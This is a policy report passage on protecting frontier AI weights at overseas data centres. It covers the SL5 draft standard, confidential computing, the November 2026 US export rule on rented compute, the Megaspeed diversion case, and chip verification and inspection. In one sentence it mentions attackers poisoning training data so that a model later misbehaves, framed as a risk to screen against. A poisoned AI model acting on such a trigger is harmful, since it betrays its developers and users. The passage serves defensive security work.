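Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their standard as a preliminary draft dated March 2026. An online version, updated on 4 June, contains 43 controls in ten families. That is few for such an ambitious goal because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. A data centre would also need most of the controls from existing high-security baselines.

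In the control on preventing exfiltration, for example, the SL5 draft overlay keeps NIST's wording, which FedRAMP's high baseline also uses. It adds that hardware must cap the outgoing data rate, so that a theft would take impractically long even if nobody noticed it. The draft does not yet give a figure for the cap.

The draft assumes the strongest attackers on RAND's scale, with up to $1 billion to spend on one operation. It is written mainly for a developer close to automating AI research, when its models may be worth more for inventing better models than for serving customers. A state would then have strong reasons to steal the models, or to sabotage them so that a rival could not use them. The draft's protections therefore cover research software and the data going into and out of the models, as well as the weights.

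Thiergart and colleagues divide the work into five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security.

The network has no connection to the internet. Within it, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", smaller networks that run only software the developer has tested and signed. An enclave cannot extend beyond one facility, and anything too large for its outgoing link must travel on encrypted disks. These rules protect the weights from spies, but they might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. That would be a serious drawback in the UAE, where the government wants to split the Abu Dhabi campus into smaller sites that are harder to destroy with missiles.

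The draft's physical stream borrows from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' standard for rooms where they handle their most sensitive information. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a well-equipped spy could use to recover information. Racks that process the weights need their own shielding, which must cut signal power by a factor of ten billion. Staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors and may not bring in wireless devices. An operator could not quickly add all of this to a finished building, so a tenant would have to ask for it before construction.

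The machine stream puts much of the security inside the accelerators. Each accelerator must have a built-in identity and control whether its host server can read its memory. It must run only signed code and encrypt its links to other accelerators, which FedRAMP's baselines do not mention. It must also resist or detect physical tampering, and may respond by erasing its data. Chips on sale do not yet meet all these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. Such features take years to build, so AI developers have to ask chip makers for them while a chip is still being designed.

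The draft sets five sensitivity levels for personnel. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the two highest levels also require interviews with the candidate and with references. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. The draft leaves open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in offices abroad to an equivalent standard. These groups could make up most of the staff at a data centre in the Gulf or south-east Asia.

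The supply chain stream covers familiar work, such as keeping a list of suppliers, checking for counterfeits and X-raying components. It also covers training data, which an attacker could poison so that a model later misbehaves. The developer holds all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers and that a solution needs a research breakthrough.

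The draft aims for developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Developers have to start the slow measures now but can adopt others later. Even this schedule may be too late, because OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, and the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, without a change of course, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

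The draft is the strictest published standard, but it does not cover serving the public, which is the work for which foreign sites make most sense. It covers training, research and a developer's internal use of its models, which developers have the best reasons to keep at home. Its isolated network contains nothing that the public can reach, and its cap on outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. A public service breaks that condition. If it sent a million users 1,000 tokens each a day, it would put out roughly 1.5 terabytes of text a year, about as much data as a frontier model's weights.

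### Help from governments

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can reach SL5 alone. Their main concern is vetting, because private employers can search only the records the law lets them see. They suggest developers might need classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information with the government, or new legal powers.

Two kinds of equipment also depend on government help. The National Security Agency certifies network encryption devices to a higher standard than the draft requires, and the Trusted Foundry programme supplies chips from vetted manufacturers, but only the US government and its contractors can get either. A developer might qualify by taking on government work, but an Emirati or Malaysian operator could not count on any of this help.

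The draft also leaves open whether accreditation by a company's own security chief "provides meaningful security assurance compared to government accreditation".

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a much larger role for the US government. The Defense or Energy Department would first fund small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train large new ones. It would then lead the construction of full-scale SL5 data centres, which the government would own and run with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. Nevo thinks a data centre this secure is unlikely without government support. The proposal does not include sites abroad, and a foreign government might not welcome a data centre owned and guarded by the US government on its territory.

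### NIST's unfinished guidance

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. In July 2026, NIST published a first step, draft Special Publication 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay. It identifies threats and makes basic recommendations, but sets no controls that an assessor could test.

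A FedRAMP file omits or barely covers some of the threats. One is an attack on the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators restart and repair a server remotely. It runs independently of the server's main software, so an intruder who takes it over can bypass many ordinary safeguards.

Guo and Tomlinson also describe a "three-way trust dilemma" in shared data centres. Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators want protection from harmful code that customers might run. Abroad, the host state is a fourth party, which the draft does not cover.

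The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to separate work. The draft describes the threats from insiders and suppliers but does not explain how to vet either. These omissions matter less in the United States, where other standards and institutions can cover some of the missing areas, but most of what changes when a data centre is abroad falls within those areas.

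Guo and Tomlinson's page on NIST's website lists the document as an initial public draft, and public comments closed on 25 September 2026. Guo and Tomlinson state that AI data centre security lacks established standards and best practices. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a separate gap analysis, looks for where the assumptions behind common standards, including NIST's main catalogue and ISO 27001, do not hold in such data centres.

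According to DHInsights, NIST's separate overlays for AI systems will cover generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents and the practices of AI developers. NIST is releasing them one at a time, and organisations can use as much or as little of them as they like.

In January, NIST (2026) published an outline for the first overlay, which deals with predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications. The outline assumes that an organisation already meets NIST's moderate baseline, which is a reasonable starting point for a bank but a low one for frontier weights. If the later overlays keep this assumption, a data centre could follow them fully and still be far from ready for a state attacker.

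### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is the main published way to protect weights while a machine is using them. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues want for accelerators, it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The server around the chip cannot read the key.
2. When the chip starts, it makes a digital fingerprint of its firmware and settings, and signs the fingerprint with a protected key.
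3. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the version it approved. This check is remote attestation.
4. If everything matches, the developer sends the weights in encrypted form.
5. The chip shuts the server out of its memory, and only then decrypts the weights.
6. The chip encrypts whatever has to leave before it lets the server back in.

An administrator with full control of the server would see only encrypted data. That closes one of the largest gaps in FedRAMP's high baseline, and it works against dishonest administrators, administrators under pressure from the host state, and intruders using a stolen administrator account.

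Attestation proves that a genuine chip has started with the approved firmware and settings. It does not show whether the approved software has flaws or who has physical access to the machine. An operator that advertises "confidential computing" should therefore be able to say which parts of the system the attestation covers. If it covers the server's main processor but not the accelerators, the weights may be exposed on the accelerators, which do most of the computation.

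The weights also remain readable inside the accelerator's cores and memory during computation, so a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might still extract them. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist, probably because most customers worry about other tenants and remote intruders, and rely on the cloud provider to guard the building. Few of those customers would want to pay the added cost of protecting a chip against a well-equipped laboratory.

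That assumption fails when the threat is the company or government that controls the building. A foreign operator can remove an accelerator from its rack and keep it indefinitely, and a host state can give the accelerator to its best engineers. Confidential computing without tamper protection would therefore help a developer most against the operator's ordinary staff and least against a determined host state.

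Requiring chips to pass attestation before the developer sends them the weights would make a seizure less rewarding. A chip normally loses the contents of its memory when it loses power, and it would have to pass attestation again to get the weights back. Police who carried off a rack of switched-off machines would probably get only hardware and encrypted files. A chip that erased its data on detecting tampering, as the SL5 draft suggests, would make it harder to take the weights from a running machine.

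Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and other fields to rank possible projects. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which would address the physical attacks, came eighth. Neither was among the six projects that the specialists considered most cost-effective. A shared library of security tools and guidance came first on that list.

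### Money and research speed

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure includes building the data centres, so it does not show how much the security adds. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus costs about $30 billion without any published requirement to meet SL5. For a project of that size, shielding and guards may be a smaller obstacle than the years it takes to get suitable chips.

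Lost research time may be the greater drawback. Researchers often inspect and change a model's weights directly to find errors or understand how the model works. RAND acknowledges that popular software for this gives researchers full access to the weights, which even SL3 forbids. The SL5 draft also bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so a researcher would have to submit each program for testing and signing before it could access the weights.

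The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether such measures are worthwhile. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer limited access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and almost harmless to legitimate work, and others considered ineffective and very disruptive.

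Better tools could reduce the conflict between security and research speed. RAND expects well-designed interfaces to let more people work with a model without being able to copy it. Thiergart and colleagues would allow AI models to run experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves, where code does not need a full human review. Neither proposal has been tested in a published trial, so nobody knows how much research speed a developer would lose.

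Nevo argues that a developer that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't, and that it would bear only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state stole or tampered with its model, while the public would bear the rest. This is a good argument for common rules, but it does not show how strict they should be.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies security rules in other industries, including nuclear power and chemicals, and compares four ways to apply such rules to AI developers.

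| Approach | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Low | Low |

The second approach would extend FedRAMP to AI developers, with independent assessors and three tiers. It would use existing institutions, but Mitch and colleagues warn that developers could avoid strict requirements by not selling to the government. They think only enforced standards could require enough security to protect against state attackers. They also warn that strict rules could slow innovation and keep small companies out of the market.

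The cost objection to SL5 is strongest for a laboratory where hundreds of researchers experiment with new models every day, and much weaker for a foreign data centre that only serves finished models. Nobody there needs to inspect the weights or test new code on them, so a developer can restrict access severely without slowing its research. Users need only the model's answers, and a text-only service is one of the interfaces RAND already accepts at SL3.

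SL4 is the most demanding published level that looks practical for such a site, though it would still require specialised hardware and an operator willing to give up control of the machines. If an operator finds even the SL3 measures too expensive, its site is suitable only for older or weaker models. Training a frontier model abroad would bring back the full slowdown in research.

### What developers say about their own security

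Public statements by frontier developers give officials little guidance. Nevo reviewed the commitments two of them had published by 2025. Google DeepMind planned SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, but SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had not committed to specific security measures for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. Both companies may have changed their plans since.

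In 2026, security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI helped Thiergart and colleagues with the SL5 draft. Their involvement shows interest in SL5 but does not show that either company has reached it, and contributors did not necessarily endorse the whole document. The SL5 Task Force states that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5. No frontier developer appears to have published an independent assessment that places it at any of RAND's security levels.

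Licensing officials or host governments should ask the developer for the same evidence they ask of the operator. RAND warns that a less secure second copy can undo the protection of an otherwise secure system. If the developer keeps the same weights at SL2 in its own offices, a thief can steal them there instead of breaking into an SL4 data centre abroad.

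## Finding and stopping unauthorised training runs

FedRAMP assessors test safeguards such as keeping customers apart and limiting what the operator's staff can see. These safeguards also make it harder to find out what a customer is computing, and confidential computing would make it harder still.

FedRAMP had little reason to check what customers use their computing for, because its customers are federal agencies, which don't need to be screened as possible fronts for foreign AI companies. A commercial data centre abroad may have dozens of tenants that no US official has heard of.

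### What an accredited site would notice

A barred customer would probably go unnoticed. FedRAMP's identity controls establish that the person logging in is entitled to use the account, but they do not require the operator to find out who owns the company that opened it or where its parent is headquartered. A subsidiary of a Chinese developer could satisfy all of these controls under its own name.

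An accredited site has a much better chance against an intruder, because its operator should be watching for unusual use of accounts. A large training job also ties up chips the tenant is paying for, so the tenant might well notice its own work slowing down. However, the operator's staff would be looking for a break-in and stolen data, and might realise only later that the intruder had been training a model.

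A tenant carrying out an unreported run is using its rented machines as usual, so nothing would trigger an alarm. But the operator knows how many chips the tenant rented and for how long, so it can calculate the largest job the tenant could have run. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. With 1,000 of them for 90 days, a tenant could do at most about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, less than a sixth of the 10^26 at which the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

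An operator could use billing records to clear many customers this way without anyone looking at their data. The records are much less useful for a customer with tens of thousands of chips, because those chips could have trained one huge model, trained many small ones, or served a finished model to the public. FedRAMP does not require the operator to do the calculation for any customer.

### Megaspeed and the gap in the export rules

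Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one in another country. BIS did not treat such rentals as exports, a position it had reaffirmed in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that giant data centres in Malaysia became a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, and describes this route as legal by design.

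Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out AI chips, raised a different concern, that the chips themselves might be going to China. It started in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in south-east Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its sales records, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

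In early 2026, Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary while trying to trace some Nvidia chips at the FBI's request. They found empty server racks and no chips (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). In November, Free Malaysia Today carried a Bloomberg report that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder.

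Neither discovery proves that Megaspeed diverted chips. In February 2026, Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence. Megaspeed says it takes its export obligations seriously, has cooperated with US authorities and has hired a law firm to count its chips.

On 23 November, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It listed six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand at the same time. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the department cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any diversion had occurred.

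Accreditation would probably not have revealed missing chips. An assessor compares the machines inside the authorisation boundary with the operator's inventory, and has no reason to look for chips the company bought for a site in another country. The blacklist had a quicker effect. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that the data centre company DayOne dropped Megaspeed's Malaysian unit after the listing.

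The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its new rule in mid-November. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal then surrounding Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom several media reports had linked to a Megaspeed executive. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). One part covers renting computing power and another covers chip diversion.

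### How the November 2026 rule works

Section 744.24 of the export regulations covers rented computing power. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre in any country will use them to give certain companies access to a significant volume of computing power. BIS will decide applications case by case.

The rule covers customers if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou company therefore counts as Chinese. Chip exporters and data centres must also check whether anyone in those places directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. A company run from Singapore with a large Chinese shareholder might pass the headquarters test, but exporters and data centres would still need to ask more about its ownership.

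**Volume.** Access is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP). The total covers a single data centre or several "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, so two sites in different cities can count as one. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues for companies to raise in comments to BIS, due by 19 January 2027.

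Under US export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A chip supplier therefore can't protect itself by asking no questions. But section 744.24 depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction, and a new data centre may not have signed most of its tenants by then.

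The rule addresses this problem by also covering changes after the sale. If a data centre later begins to provide such access above the threshold, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must get a licence, even if that company had no part in the original purchase.

Some data centres were already providing this much computing power to covered companies before the rule appeared. To continue, they must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. The threat of restrictions matters most to operators that still need to buy American chips. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

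The part on diversion requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Its exemption for companies headquartered in the United States does not cover section 744.24, so an American operator in Malaysia still has to monitor how much computing power it gives Chinese customers. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says it will consider measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

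Under Section 744.24, an operator needs to know who the customer is and how much computing power the customer can use. It can answer both questions from contracts, company records and its own equipment lists. It largely avoids having to determine what the customer is computing, which is the hardest question for an operator. It does not have to tell training from serving, because BIS wants to limit both.

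The licence requirement has one exception, for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Several large Chinese internet companies build both recommender systems and language models, and both kinds of work can run on the same chips. An operator that relies on this exemption therefore has to know what its customer is running, and accreditation does not provide evidence of that.

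### How large the threshold is

A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A total TPP of 12,000,000 is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

No data centre keeps its chips at full speed throughout a training run, so the following estimates assume 40% of full speed. At that rate, 760 H100s perform 760 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 3 × 10^17, operations a second. They would need about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or more than ten years, to perform 10^26 operations.

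For comparison, G42 and Humain are each approved to buy up to 35,000 GB300-class chips. Each chip can perform about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, based on Nvidia's published figures.

| Chips | Operations a second at 40% | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s, about the threshold | 3.0 × 10^17 | 10.5 years |
| 30,000 H100s | 1.2 × 10^19 | 14 weeks |
| 35,000 GB300-class chips | 3.5 × 10^19 | 33 days |

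The threshold is therefore far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. That gives BIS a wide safety margin, but the rule also covers much ordinary business. A company might rent 760 H100s to serve a chatbot or adapt an existing model to its needs.

A large site could exceed the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP without its operator noticing any change in the total workload. For a chip that handles several number formats, the regulations use the format with the highest TPP. For a GB300-class chip, this is 4-bit arithmetic, at about 15,000 × 4, or 60,000 TPP. At that rate, 200 chips reach the threshold, which is less than 0.6% of a site with 35,000. The site's electricity bill would look much the same whether or not the threshold was exceeded, so the operator has to check each customer individually.

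### Checking customers and their jobs

Cloud providers can check who their customers are and who owns them, much as banks already do. In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their ultimate owners, and to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. BIS had not finalised the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

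That proposal was for American cloud providers, so a data centre owned by an Emirati or Malaysian company would largely have been outside it. The November 2026 rule covers those operators through the chips they buy. It requires ownership checks, but a supplier or licensing official still needs a way to tell whether the operator does them properly.

Accreditation could help here with few changes. An assessor could pick a sample of tenants, trace their ownership independently and compare the results with the operator's files. The assessor could also compare the chips on each tenant's bill with the machines assigned to that tenant. Neither test would involve looking at a tenant's data. A recent independent test would also give an honest operator good evidence that it had not deliberately ignored a suspicious customer.

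Identity checks don't reveal what an authorised customer is running, so some governments have required reports of large training jobs. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked it. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. At 40% of full speed, 760 H100s would take just over a year to reach the EU threshold.

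Both measures put the duty on the developer, so a developer that stays silent may go unnoticed. If the data centre's operator also reported, officials could compare the two sets of reports and find some of these cases. The operator would report only the number of chips, the dates and the largest job those chips could have run. Similarly, guidance issued with the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule called for cloud providers to ask, in some cases, whether a customer intended to export the model it was training, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

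Congress may go further than BIS has. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, whereas section 744.24 applies to the export and transfer of the chips. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, report that RASA has passed the House of Representatives. In early December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, still listed it as upcoming legislation. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, proposed that exported AI chips have a way to verify their location.

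### Verifying where the chips are

The simplest way to verify a chip's location is to inspect the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could do this immediately if the operator and the host state let the inspectors in. Inspectors who regularly counted the chips at each declared site could have found the empty racks in Indonesia.

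Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area down. A slow reply is harder to interpret because the network may just be congested.

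This method needs no visit and can reveal no more than a chip's general location, which makes it easier for an operator to accept. But Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, and that chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on the method. In December 2025, Nvidia described a service that customers can choose to install to monitor their chips, including their location. G42 also plans to verify the location of its chips, but both measures depend on the operator being willing to cooperate.

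Patel and colleagues, writing for the market research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, nearly a third of the capacity planned for the whole Abu Dhabi campus. Location checks could help detect chips that have been moved, but they would not detect a barred customer training a model on chips that stay in their declared rack.

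### Verifying what the chips are doing

Scher and Thiergart also examine how an outsider could verify that a data centre is not carrying out a large training run. They mainly consider treaties between rival states such as the United States and China, and assume that a well-resourced government is trying to cheat. A commercial operator that wants to keep buying chips would usually be a weaker opponent, though one backed by the host state might not be.

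One approach resembles a financial audit. The operator records what every chip was doing, a verifier checks the record, and both calculate whether the unexplained time would be enough for a forbidden run. At 40% of full speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours on GB300-class chips. A site with 35,000 of these chips has about 307 million chip-hours in a year. To rule out one such run, the verifier would have to account for about 91% of the year's chip time, or more if the chips could run more efficiently.

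Checking the register is the difficult part. A verifier could repeat a sample of the declared jobs and see whether the results match, but it would need the tenant's code and data. The jobs would have to be rerun at a computing site that both sides trust not to leak this material, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The verifier could instead try to recognise training from outside signs such as power consumption. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a government trying to hide the training, but more feasible if the verifier has temporary access to the code.

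Limiting the connections between chips looks more practical. A frontier training run must constantly move huge amounts of data between thousands of chips, while a group of chips serving a text model sends out little more than its answers. In one example, each group of 128 chips has fast internal links but only a slow connection to anything outside. The chips can still serve a model, but they can't efficiently join a large training run. This doesn't require anyone to see the tenant's code, and Scher and Thiergart think it needs only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring.

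Restricting the speed of connections between chips would suit a foreign site whose licence or contract allows it only to serve finished models. An assessor could inspect the cables and network equipment before the tenant moved in and check them again on later visits. The restriction would also support the limits on outgoing data that protect weights. It would be useless at a site permitted to train models, because training requires fast connections between chips.

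A more ambitious design puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the job the tenant declared, without revealing the contents to the verifier. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, but they judged most of the methods they reviewed to be years of research away.

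| Method | What it can reveal or prevent | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity checks | Who owns and controls a tenant | Usable now |
| Reports of large jobs | A job's size and stated purpose | Usable now, but depends on honest reports |
| Counting chips on site | Missing chips | Usable now, with access to the building |
| Location checks by the chip | A chip's general location | Early products; needs stronger protection against tampering |
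| Limits on connections between chips | Prevents efficient large-scale training | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Repeating declared jobs | False entries in a register | Needs a computing site that both sides trust |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Work that differs from the declared job | Needs design and testing |

Staff can also provide evidence. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, and both can reveal what a computation is for, which meters do not record. Foreign technicians who need the host state's permission to stay in the country would speak up only if they had some protection.

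### Privacy and trade secrets

Tenants have strong reasons to object to an operator inspecting their jobs, especially abroad. A developer's training code shows how it builds its models, and an operator that could read the code might copy it or have to give it to the host state. Inspections meant to catch unauthorised runs would then create a new way to steal the most valuable research on the site.

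Confidential computing still allows oversight based on ownership, chip counts and connections, since none of these require access to the tenant's code. It can also help with checks on the code itself. It could let a chip prove that it ran a program both sides had approved, without showing either side the other's data. Scher and Thiergart caution that existing chips may not be secure enough for this against a capable state.

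The size and timing of a job can be a trade secret too. If a rival learned that a developer had just begun a three-month run on 35,000 chips, it could guess roughly when to expect a new model. Officials could reduce the harm by accepting reports in broad size bands and keeping them confidential, as US law generally requires for export licence files. They would also have to decide which government receives the reports. An American developer in Abu Dhabi might be willing to report to the US Commerce Department but not to the UAE, whose national security adviser controls G42. The UAE might not want data centres on its soil to report only to the US government.

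Identity checks also raise the concern that governments will use them to watch ordinary people, but a high threshold largely addresses this. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, renting 760 H100s for a year would cost more than $13 million. Few individuals or small research groups rent on that scale, so most could be exempt from the ownership checks.

The commercial objection is harder to answer. Foreign customers may not want to tell an American regulator, even indirectly, who owns them and how much computing they do, and some will look for suppliers that don't ask. According to SemiAnalysis, as relayed by AIAIAI.FYI, $12.58 billion in AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the November rule, and banks have put related loans on hold. Some of that business was with the Chinese companies that BIS meant to restrict, so the total overstates the harm the rule has done to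 everyone else. BIS could reduce that harm by telling operators exactly which ownership records it will accept, so that legitimate customers don't lose months while suppliers work out what to ask for.

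## Who would inspect foreign sites, and what follows a failure

US officials have no power of their own to enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Malaysia. They can enter if the operator agrees or the host state orders it to admit them. Even good rules on model weights and customers would achieve little abroad unless someone could enter the building, understand the machines, and impose a penalty the operator feared.

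### Four possible inspectors

| Inspector | Right of entry | Technical skill | Independence | Present staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private assessor under FedRAMP rules | A contract with the operator | Strong on cloud controls, with little public record on AI accelerators | The operator usually pays | Roughly 40 recognised firms |
| US export control officer | Consent of the operator, and often of the host state | Tracing goods and investigating companies | Independent of the operator, but follows US policy | 25 abroad in July 2026 |
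| Host state's agency | National law | Varies widely | Weak if the government owns the site or wants the weights | No published count for AI data centres |
| Joint or international body | An agreement between governments, which nobody has yet concluded | Would have to recruit specialists | Depends on who appoints and pays the inspectors | None |

A private assessor can stay for weeks, interview staff and test the machines. But its right to be there ends with its contract, and it can make surprise visits only if the contract allows them. The host state can also refuse visas to its staff. If the operator won't open a room, the assessor can only withhold its approval. Having the tenant hire the assessor removes the conflict of interest that arises when the operator pays, but the inspection still needs the operator's consent.

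BIS posts export control officers at US embassies and consulates. It had 12 abroad in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios (2025). A year later, Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler 2026). Kessler said its enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and asked for 669 enforcement positions, up from 299.

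Congress may not provide all the money. *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, puts the request for the whole bureau at $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* describes a bill that would provide $414.2 million.

The officers' main tool is the end-use check, a visit to confirm that the buyer is keeping exported goods where it said it would and using them as promised. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. Export control officers carried out about 88% of them, or roughly 1,600. That averages about 135 checks per officer, or more than two a week, if there are 12 officers, and about 65 per officer if there are 25.

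An officer on that schedule could count chips and compare serial numbers, but could hardly spend weeks finding out who can read a server's memory. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before shipment, when a refusal is least disruptive. The budget request includes 38 positions for engineers and technical experts, but they would mainly support enforcement cases.

BIS can't force a foreign site to admit its inspectors, so it penalises companies it can't check. Under a policy from October 2022, it gives a company 60 days to complete a requested check, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. If the check isn't completed by then, BIS puts the company on the Unverified List to warn exporters that it could not confirm how the company uses American goods. If the check still hasn't happened after another 60 days because the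 host government has not cooperated, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List.

The rule penalises a company for its government's refusal, which may be unfair. According to JD Supra, many Chinese companies blamed their government's policies for checks they could not complete. But without the rule, a host state could protect any company by declining to schedule a visit. Companies can also obstruct checks themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security blacklisted an Indian company, AR Sales, partly for evasive behaviour that prevented checks or made them inaccurate.

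The two waiting periods add up to 120 days. A thief could copy the weights on the first day, and a site with 35,000 GB300-class chips, the number G42 may buy, could complete three training runs of 10^26 operations in the 120 days.

The host state's officials have the strongest right of entry. Indonesian police, not American agents, found Megaspeed's empty racks. Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required permits for exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips, so its officials have their own reasons to find out where the chips are. But ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, warned Congress that smugglers often use intermediaries in "jurisdictions with limited enforcement capacity".

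Even an excellent UAE inspector would lack independence, because the inspector would work for a government whose national security adviser controls G42. The developer would also be letting a foreign official into the rooms it most wants to protect.

A joint team could combine the candidates' strengths. Host officials could provide legal entry, export control officers could count chips and check customers, and specialists chosen by the developer or the US government could test how well the weights are protected. The specialists could use a dummy file so that nobody on the team needed access to real weights. The operator and the host state would have to accept these terms before the first shipment, while both still had something to gain by agreeing.

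### Precedents from defence contracting

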